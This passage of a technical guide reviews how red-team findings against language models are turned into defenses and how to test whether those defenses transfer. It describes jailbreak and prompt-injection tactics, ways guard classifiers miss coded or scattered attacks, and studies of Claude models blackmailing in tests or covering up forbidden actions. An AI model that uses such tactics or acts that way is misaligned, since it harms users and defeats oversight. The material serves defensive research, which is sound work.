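Training on the advice matched training on the largest test-like set, with about one 28th of the text. The advice-trained model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehavior.

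The advice worked only because Claude revised it in a last step, rereading each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewriting the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely below where it started. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

Moving to a different kind of scenario therefore did very little by itself, and most of the benefit depended on the answers. But rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The model was also still learning from examples, although these included the principle.

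### Would this work against attackers?

Kutasov and colleagues studied misconduct by the model itself, so applying their results to jailbreaks and prompt injections is an inference. Their tests are also static, whereas an attacker can look for a case the model's reasons don't cover, or argue that those reasons support complying.

The researchers consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem such as "susceptibility to a specific jailbreak". They were wary of it here because they saw the blackmail as a symptom of a broader failure. Training on scenarios like the test could remove the symptom but leave the failure, which the test would then no longer detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained without such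 scenarios.

A curator therefore has to judge whether a finding reveals a narrow problem or a broad one. The past-tense jailbreak looks narrow, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped it with a few hundred examples, though this caused some over-refusal. If several unrelated tactics all lead an assistant to take the same unauthorized action, it probably hasn't learned whose instructions to follow, and more examples of each tactic may not teach it that.

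Following the advice dataset's approach, developers could try training the assistant in the payee case to advise employees who have received a suspicious request. No published study appears to have tested this kind of training against prompt injection. Nor does anyone appear to have compared how a model trained on recorded attacks and one trained on principles drawn from the same attacks handle unseen tactics.

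### Training on the rules themselves

A model can also learn from text about its rules. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution, and added stories about AIs that behave as it describes. A model trained on a large set of these texts had a blackmail rate of 19%, compared with 65% without them. These figures can't be compared with those in the table, because they cover only blackmail and the models started from an earlier stage of training.

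What the model learned carried over to quite different situations. The stories weren't written with blackmail in mind, and the constitution doesn't directly mention the test scenarios. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefit also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the method needs a lot of text. One collection had more than 300 million tokens, and the blackmail rate was still falling as the researchers added more.

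Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text or explored the constitution freely, as a student might in an essay about their country's constitution.

Kutasov and colleagues think this training works because a model falls back on its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs, when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Claude 4's safety training was mostly ordinary chats, so it didn't fully cover situations where the model acted as an agent. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. These findings fit the explanation, but the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

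OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an earlier way to teach a model the text of its rules, which the company used for its first reasoning models. The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It places the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt and has the model reason about the policy before it answers.
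3. It removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so the model has to learn the policy and how to apply it.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which a second model with access to the policy scores the answers.

Earlier methods used written rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to infer the rules from those rewards. In OpenAI's example of the new method, a user sends an encoded request for help hiding from the police. The model decodes the request, recognizes the trick and applies the policy on helping with crimes, without needing a separate rule about codes.

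OpenAI reports that o1, which was trained on the text of the company's safety policy, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy. Refusal training on labeled examples might also have worked better in a model that reasons first.

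Later work has used strong reasoning models to teach weaker ones in the same way. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in such models to the base model, the version before this training. This is close to Kutasov and colleagues' explanation, since in both cases older behavior persists after the model is taught new rules.

### Written rules that generate training data

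Rules can also guide the training of a guard classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote lists of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution, and used the lists to generate training data. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.

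A language model without safety training wrote requests and replies for both lists. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these texts and applied known jailbreak techniques to them. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones, and added ordinary harmless requests. They trained one classifier to screen the user's input and another to check the reply as the model writes it and stop it if it becomes harmful.

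These rules describe what the attacker wants, so they still apply when someone invents a new tactic. The training data includes known disguises to help the classifier recognize forbidden content in unfamiliar forms.

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting outsiders to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Their goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got at least half the detail of an unguarded model on all ten questions. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unguarded model, the best jailbreak succeeded on five questions.

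The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for practical use. For a second version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the permitted list, adjusted the thresholds and varied the training data more. In automated tests on chemical weapons, this version cut the attack success rate from 86% to below 5%. The test attacks used techniques and disguises that the researchers had left out of the training data, and some targeted classifiers specifically. This is good evidence of transfer to new tactics, but only for a fixed set of attacks, because the human attackers faced only the prototype.

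The second version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the drop in refusals from the first version can't all be attributed to the longer permitted list, but they consider such a list essential for limiting over-refusal.

### When a classifier can't see the violation

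A good rule doesn't help if the classifier sees only part of the evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text and have the model put it back together. They could also have the model reply in coded language, which looked harmless to a classifier that read only the reply. Such attacks often make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

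The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. Cunningham and colleagues made one by letting an input classifier keep reading while the model answered, without training it specially for this. The existing rules already covered the coded replies, but the old output classifier couldn't recognize them as violations. The new classifier was also larger than the old one, which may explain some of the improvement.

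Reading every exchange with this classifier cost 50% more than the old system, so the researchers next put a smaller classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final version, a linear probe does this first check. A linear probe is a simple formula that calculates a score from the activations of the model it protects, so it costs almost nothing to run. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

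*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

The table compares the four designs and gives their cost relative to the earlier design. A serious failure is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Serious failures found | Attack queries | Cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
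| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the differences in robustness are based on very few failures. At the first design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce three or four serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds.

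Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours of attacks. Participants in the reward program also didn't find one for the third design that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The result for the final design may therefore depend on who was attacking it.

### Giving a detector a list of tactics

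A team can describe known tactics to a general-purpose model and ask it to look for them, instead of training a classifier. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 in *Guarding the Guardrails*. They had 48 students attack Minerva, a small Italian language model, and sorted the resulting 1,364 conversations into a taxonomy with seven families, such as impersonation, persuasion and false claims of special privileges.

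The test used 91 conversations in which the attack had worked. GPT-5 saw only the user's messages and had to decide whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognized 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attacks it had previously missed and missed two it had previously caught, so the improvement is probably not due to chance.

However, every conversation in the test was an attack. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the taxonomy may just have made GPT-5 more suspicious. In a second test, GPT-5 had to name the techniques in each conversation. The share it identified, counted by family, rose only from 22% to 26%, so recognizing particular tactics may explain little of the improvement in detection. Giarrusso and colleagues had also refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same challenge. The experiment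 therefore doesn't show whether a list of known tactics helps a model detect unknown ones.

### Turning a finding into a principle

There is no standard procedure for turning a finding into a principle, but these methods suggest what the principle should contain. For example, a finding might be that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions when a user asks for them as part of a bedtime story.

A principle should start with the boundary that the chatbot crossed. "Don't fall for stories" describes the attacker's trick rather than what the chatbot should have done. A better version is that a story must not contain instructions a reader could follow to cause serious harm. For an agent, the boundary is often about who can authorize an action.

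The next step is to list what may vary without changing the answer. The story could be a play or a game, in any language, the request could build up over several messages, and the dangerous subject could change. The reply must still contain instructions that work. This list can also serve as a brief for proliferation, since it specifies what the generated variants should change.

The list should include features that seem irrelevant. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to harmful chat requests, training on the modified data reduced misbehavior in the agent tests slightly faster, even though the model never needed the tools and the users' requests were unchanged.

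Then add a harmless counterexample that is as close to the boundary as possible. A story about a cheerful rabbit is too easy. A story in which a witch poisons a king is much more useful, because it shares the form and the subject of the attack but contains no usable recipe. The finished principle might read:

> A story may describe dangerous acts, but it must not include instructions that a reader could follow to cause serious harm. The genre, language and number of messages make no difference, because the instructions work just as well outside the story. A tale in which a witch poisons a king is fine if nobody could use it to make a poison.

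The second sentence gives the reason, and *Teaching Claude Why* suggests from its results that this is worth including. The team can then test the principle on its other findings. If the principle permits a reply that everyone agrees was a failure, either the boundary is in the wrong place or that finding needs its own principle.

### How principles fail

Some principles are too vague to decide a case. "Be careful with fiction" doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write the story about the witch. A simple check is to give the draft to two people who haven't seen the original finding and ask them to judge 20 new cases, half of them harmless. Suppose they agree on 14. That sounds respectable, but if each of them permits half the cases at random, they will agree on about 10 by luck. The usual correction for this is

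*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

which gives (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. The cases they disagree about show which part of the rule needs work.

A vague standard can also make the training data worse. Kutasov and colleagues found that choosing responses with a general model of which answers people prefer worked worse than using a judge that checked specifically whether the assistant had resisted the temptation. They think the preference model was poor at recognizing good behavior in these scenarios.

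Other principles are too broad. A rule against any story that mentions poison would block the original attack, but it would also block much detective fiction. An average refusal rate can hide this problem. If chemistry questions make up 1% of traffic and a guard wrongly refuses a fifth of them, overall refusals rise by only 0.2 percentage points, but chemistry students will find the product very frustrating. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

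A model may also recite a principle without using it. Kutasov and colleagues worried that training on documents would have this effect. They found that models with better recall of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and did better on the blackmail test. This suggests the models learned more than the words. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, which could have improved recall and behavior separately.

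There were also signs of a gap between what the models knew about the principles and how they answered. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution without improving the open-ended answers. He et al. saw a similar gap in agents that followed injected instructions they had just called untrustworthy.

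To check whether a model can apply a principle or only recite it, a team can ask the model to explain the principle, then give it new cases that call for the principle without mentioning it, and score only what the model does. Its written reasoning is weaker evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what such a model writes about a principle may leave out much of what led to its decision.

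### How far does alignment training generalize?

In the update, written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey also warns more broadly that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This seems to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published seven months earlier.

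The two can be reconciled. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to three tests and a broader audit, but they warned that Claude might still cause harm in situations their tests didn't cover. By December, Lindsey could point to real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every new Claude model since Opus 4.5, so some of the models involved had probably received this training. It may have improved their behavior, but it evidently did not make them reliable.

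*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. AI agents developed training methods for ten known failures, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also reduced these failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

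However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and the agents developed their methods by improving their scores on those benchmarks. Chen and colleagues show that training can generalize well within a type of failure that is already defined and measurable. A red-team finding often gives defenders that kind of target. Lindsey's warning about narrow contexts matters more for failures that no red team has found yet.

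## How can one test whether a lesson has transferred?

A test of transfer uses attacks that differ from the ones a team used to build its defense, and the meaning of a good result depends on how they differ. A defense may stop new requests made under a familiar pretext but fail against a new pretext, or it may stop both until attackers can study it. The table lists six tests, roughly from easiest to hardest. The examples come from the invented payee case, in which an email falsely claims the authority to change a supplier's account.

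| What is new in the test | Example from the payee case | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The payload | The same false authority, but the email asks for the payroll file | The defense doesn't depend on the request |
| The variant | The same claim in a different format or language | The defense recognizes more forms of the tactic than it trained on |
| The tactic | The email appeals to an emergency instead | The defense has learned something that different tactics share |
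| The dataset | Injected emails that another organization collected | The result doesn't depend on the quirks of one collection |
| The date | Attacks that first appeared after the training data ends | The defense held up for the period tested |
| The attacker's knowledge | People who know the defense revise their emails until one works | These attackers failed with the time and access they had |

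The order is only approximate. Another organization's dataset may contain only familiar tactics, and next month's attackers may reuse an old one. Passing a harder test therefore doesn't guarantee passing the easier ones, so a team should report each result separately.

### Fix the false-positive rate first

A guard classifier usually scores each input and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks, but it also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the guard blocks. A low attack success rate (ASR) therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

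In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a Llama model as a detector under four sets of instructions. With one set, it caught 11.0% of injections hidden in outside material and flagged 1.4% of harmless texts. With another, it caught 93.0% but flagged 18.9% of harmless texts, including 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. The second set looks far better on attack success rate (ASR) alone, but it flags too many harmless emails to be usable for screening email.

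One common way to compare detectors without choosing a threshold is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It has a simple interpretation:

*AUC = the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text*

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. But the AUC can be misleading because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would block far too much. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal states. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 labeled examples. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for one family of jailbreaks, but it caught only 11.4% of them when the threshold was set for a false-positive rate of about 5%. Raising the measured false-positive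 rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection to 100%, because the missed attacks had all scored just below the first threshold.

To fix the false-positive rate at 5%, a team scores a set of harmless texts and sets the threshold so that 95% of them score below it. The choice of harmless texts can greatly change both the false-positive rate on real prompts and the share of attacks caught. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on written instructions from a public dataset, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. On Llama-2, that threshold caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts returned the false-positive rate to about 5% but lowered average detection to 57.0%.

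Even 5% is too high for many products, since attacks are rare. The share of alarms that are real is

*precision = πd / ( πd + (1 − π)f )*

where *π* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* is the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* is the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated this for a prompt-injection detector that flagged about 1.3% of ordinary harmless prompts. If one input in ten is an attack, 89% of its alarms are real. If one in a thousand is, only 7% are. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting detection at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that level, none of the four detectors of internal states caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although average AUCs reached 0.962.

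### Changing the request but keeping the attack

The jailbreak family that MTK mostly missed adds a string of characters to a harmful request. All the published examples contained the same request and differed mainly in the string, so MTK might have missed them because of something peculiar to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built SAA-850, which applies the same attack construction to 850 different harmful requests. They also tested those requests without the added string. The table shows the share that MTK caught with its threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate.

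| Protected model | Published examples, one request | SAA-850 | SAA-850 without the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral | 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

The first two columns are almost the same, so the particular request hardly mattered. On the two Llama models, MTK detected the requests alone but not with the string added, so it had learned something about harmful requests but not about this attack. The last column shows that on Mistral, MTK caught nearly everything even without the string, so its high score there isn't evidence that it had learned to recognize the attack. That score was also partly luck. When the researchers reran MTK with 50 different random seeds, which changed the labeled examples among other things, its detection of the published attacks on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

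A red team can apply the same design to its own findings by testing old and new payloads with both old and new tactics. If detection falls only when the payload is new, the defense has learned the old requests. If it falls only when the tactic is new, the defense has learned the old tactics and needs examples of others.

The researchers also tried to repair the weakness by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful examples with texts built like the attack but separate from the test set, then setting the threshold again. On Llama-3, detection of this family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Swapping in ordinary harmful prompts instead changed almost nothing. On Mistral, the repair lowered detection of the targeted family from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Testing only the targeted family would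 have missed the damage to the others.

These are older models, and the attackers did not adapt to the detectors. The study also measures how many attack prompts the detectors caught, whether or not the attacks would have worked.

### When the kind of attack changes

A guard's threshold usually stays the same when attackers change their methods. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors under this condition, one from the security company ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on a collection of direct injections, which users type themselves, and kept it for every other test. The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed.

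| Attacks | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Scams or misinformation inserted in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Harmless-looking instructions inserted in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The larger Prompt Guard caught most of the scams but few of the harmless-looking instructions. Further tests suggested that it responds to harmful wording and hardly at all to the presence of a planted instruction. It would probably miss an email that politely asks for a change of payee.

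The detectors also gave the missed attacks very low scores. Biswas defines severity as the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks, where *p* is the detector's estimate of the probability that the input is an attack. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. Biswas acknowledges that this is partly due to the low thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so severity could not have been below 0.97. The missed attacks' average scores are better evidence. They were about 0.001 to 0.007, well below most of the thresholds, so sending borderline cases to a person would catch few of the missed attacks.

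A standard calibration check can hide the low scores a detector gives to attacks. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, one in ten of the inputs it scores at 0.1 are attacks. On 838 documents, 60 of which contained inserted scams, the larger Prompt Guard model had a fairly low overall calibration error of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The overall error was low because most of the documents were harmless and the model correctly gave them low scores.

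Resetting the threshold helps only if the scores still separate attacks from harmless texts. The scores from ProtectAI's detector no longer separated them for the documents. Its AUC was below 0.5, and with a new threshold that flagged only 1% of the harmless documents, it missed over 98% of the attacks. A general language model used as a detector missed 80.5% of the harmless-looking instructions at its original threshold, but its AUC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. A lower threshold would probably have caught many of the instructions it missed. A team should check both the AUC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, because a misplaced threshold is much easier to fix than scores that don't separate attacks from harmless texts.

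Biswas tested the detectors as released, so some of these attacks may have been in their training data. The two document tests also use only 60 and 150 attacks, all from one source.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers often combine many datasets, split the pooled examples at random and test on the part they set aside. A detector can then do well by recognizing which dataset a text comes from. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only office email, any feature that distinguishes the two datasets also predicts whether a text is an attack.

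Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing removes this advantage. Given datasets *D₁* to *D_K*, the tester trains a classifier *f₋ᵢ* on all of them except *Dᵢ* and then measures its performance on *Dᵢ*:

*LODOᵢ = Metric( f₋ᵢ , Dᵢ )*

In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, the tester trains a detector on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. Fomin took the method from research on other kinds of data and applied it to 18 datasets, which include AdvBench, HarmBench, jailbreaks, injections and ordinary prompts. They contain about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The detectors were linear probes on a language model's activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary random splits and 0.997 on the datasets' official test sets, but only 0.912 under LODO. The chance that a probe ranked a randomly chosen attack below a randomly chosen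 harmless text was therefore 0.4% in random splits and 8.8% under LODO.

| Model whose activations the detector reads | AUC, random splits | AUC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the two rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. All four AUCs were nearly perfect on the random splits, so those splits would not have revealed that the Qwen detectors generalize much worse.

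Results for individual datasets varied even more. The Llama detector's accuracy on one collection of injections and jailbreaks fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when that collection was left out of its training data, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The Llama detector caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, and the smallest Qwen detector caught none. An average LODO score is therefore a poor predictor of how a detector will do on a particular new source.

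Some of the drop in AUC may occur because LODO pools scores from separately trained classifiers, whose scales may not match. Datasets with only attacks or only harmless texts do not explain the whole problem, because the average gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points among five datasets that contain a substantial share of both.

### Looking for dataset shortcuts

To see what the detectors had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept. A simple classifier identified which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy using these features, and 89.1% using the raw activations that the main detectors take as input.

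A retention metric then tests whether each feature is useful beyond a single dataset. If *wⱼ* is the weight of feature *j* in a detector trained on everything, and *wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾* is its weight when training leaves out dataset *i*, then

*retentionⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )*

A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A value near 0 means it loses nearly all its weight when one particular dataset is missing. A negative value means it switches from evidence of an attack to evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse. One feature seemed to distinguish attacks from harmless texts well but kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

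Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) were shortcuts, compared with 44% on Gemma. The share on Llama rises from 14% to 56% as the cutoff rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so the list of features to inspect is more useful than the exact percentage.

These shortcuts may not cause the LODO gap, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Removing all 14 from the Llama detector changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Seven standard remedies, six for Llama and one for Gemma, also failed to close the gap.

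| Remedy | Change in overall LODO score, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the detector to hide which dataset a text came from | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give every dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
| Partly even out the weights of the datasets | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
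| Ignore the shortcut features | +0.7 |

The second remedy, removing the directions that identify a dataset, raised accuracy on one set of injected emails by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Information about where a text came from apparently overlaps with information about whether it is an attack, so a trainer can't simply delete one and keep the other. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and a better method may exist.

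LODO's reliability also depends on the choice of datasets. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together instead of one at a time, detection of direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Training on either one had helped the detector with the other, as one would expect of two lists of bluntly worded harmful requests. A team should leave out related datasets together, just as it keeps near-duplicates on one side of a split. LODO also uses fixed attacks, so a good result doesn't show that a detector can resist someone trying to evade it.

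### Harmless look-alikes

Unlike the previous tests, harmless texts that use the same words as attacks can show directly whether a guard has learned how attacks work or only the words they contain. For example, a guard that has learned only the word "ignore" will block a programmer's harmless question about whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu (2024) built a set of such texts, called NotInject, in *InjecGuard*. They looked for words that rank much higher in prompt injections than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore", and had a language model write harmless sentences around them. After checking the sentences, they kept 339, split equally among those with one, two and three trigger words.

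In 2024, the four open-source guards that Li and Liu tested classified fewer than 60% of these sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Newer guards do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Of the four other guards it names, two flagged none of the sentences and two flagged at most 3.5%, but those two also flagged more as the number of trigger words rose. That rise is a useful sign, because extra trigger words shouldn't matter to a guard that has learned what an attack is. The results also depend on the threshold. At the thresholds in Biswas's study, ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of NotInject, and the two versions of Prompt Guard flagged 19% and 13%.

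Look-alikes can also test whether a fix for over-refusal transfers. Shire and Kim fine-tuned two small language models as injection detectors. They tested the detectors on harmless prompts about security and AI instructions, 600 of which they wrote themselves and 872 of which they selected by topic from public datasets. They then retrained them with 419 extra harmless examples similar to the ones they had written. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each detector flagged.

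| Detector | Written prompts, before | Written prompts, after | Public prompts, before | Public prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The extra examples almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts but barely changed DeBERTa's results on public prompts from elsewhere. Varying the number of extra examples from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference to results on the public prompts. Adding harmless examples that resemble the public prompts might work better, but no experiment tested this.

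Before this retraining, DeBERTa had an F1 score of 98.8 out of 100 on an ordinary test set, so that test didn't reveal the problem. Changing the threshold didn't solve it, because even the best threshold that kept F1 at 95 or above flagged an average of 22.6% of the public prompts. These rates don't predict false alarms in everyday use, because every prompt was about a sensitive topic, but they matter to a company whose customers often ask about security.

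The same caution applies to InjecGuard, the guard that Li and Liu built to reduce false alarms. They didn't train it on NotInject, to keep the test fair. They tested their first version on single tokens, collected the ones it wrongly flagged, and had a language model write 1,000 harmless examples around them. But these examples and NotInject came from the same language model and followed the same pattern of one, two or three trigger words. Some of InjecGuard's success on NotInject may therefore come from that shared style, so harmless prompts from another source would be a stronger test.

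### Attacks that came later

A random split also lets a defense train on attacks newer than the ones it is tested on. If a new jailbreak appears in June and a team splits the whole year's findings at random, some of the June attacks will probably end up in training and help the defense pass a test on attacks from March and July. In real use, the defense would have had no examples of the jailbreak when it first appeared.

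*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) compared random and time-based splits for two well-known malware classifiers, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With random splits, the F1 scores were 91 and 83 out of 100. Training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years lowered the scores to 58 and 32. Malware comes in families of related programs, and a random split puts at least one member of almost every family into the training data.

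The dates of the harmless examples matter too. In another version of the test, the malware was in the right order but the harmless apps came from a different period. The classifiers scored 77 and 65, well above their realistic scores, probably because they could partly tell old apps from new ones. A red team would create the same problem by combining this year's attacks with harmless chats from a public dataset that is several years old.

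Too high a share of malicious examples can inflate scores even when the training data predates the test data. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, the second classifier's F1 score on later apps was 96 instead of 32. Test sets for guard classifiers are often about half attacks, a far higher share than most products receive.

To run a time-ordered test, a team needs the date when each attack first appeared, which may be much earlier than the date someone added it to the file. The team trains the guard on everything before a cutoff and tests it on each later month separately to see how quickly performance declines. If the guard is built on a language model, the cutoff should also come after that model's training data ends, because the data may otherwise include online discussion of the test attacks.

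Passing such a test supports a claim only about the months it covers. An extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even regular retraining may not keep a classifier's performance steady. Malware changes for different reasons than jailbreaks do, so the size of these drops can't be used to predict how much red-team defenses will decline. Those defenses probably do decline, since *JailbreaksOverTime* found that a fixed jailbreak classifier also became ineffective over time.

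### Attackers who know the defense

In all the tests so far, somebody chose the attacks without looking at the defense. Defenses that do well on such static tests often fail against adaptive attackers, as PIGuard did in He and colleagues' experiments. Anyone reporting an adaptive test should say what the attackers knew, how many attempts they had and whether they could see the guard's scores.

A test with no successful attacks still leaves room for some. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*, so 300 failures are compatible with a rate of up to 1% per attempt. An attacker who can make *k* attempts then succeeds at least once with probability

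*1 − (1 − p)^k*

which is 63% for 100 attempts at 1% each. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, and a more skilled attacker may have a much higher rate from the start. The formula only corrects the impression that zero successes means zero risk.

### Keeping a test unseen

Held-out tests and regression tests serve different purposes, even if both use the same kinds of attack. A team can train freely on the old failures in its regression tests, and should keep those tests for as long as the product exists. A held-out test estimates how well the defense handles attacks that played no part in building it, so a finding no longer belongs in that test once the team has trained on it. The defense may then pass because it was trained on the answer, just as Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in a test that resembled its training scenarios.

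A team shouldn't leave a serious vulnerability unfixed just to preserve its test. When a held-out attack succeeds, the team should fix the problem, move the finding and its close relatives to the regression suite, and find a new held-out attack to replace it. In the payee case, if the held-out emergency emails succeed and the company trains on them, it needs to test against another unseen tactic before it can claim transfer again.

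Repeated testing also makes a held-out set less reliable, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a defense that all have a true ASR of 20%, and tests each on the same 100 attacks. Chance moves each result by about four points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 versions will show an ASR of about 12.5%, and the team will report an improvement that doesn't exist. It can avoid this by using one set of attacks to choose a version and another to measure that version once.

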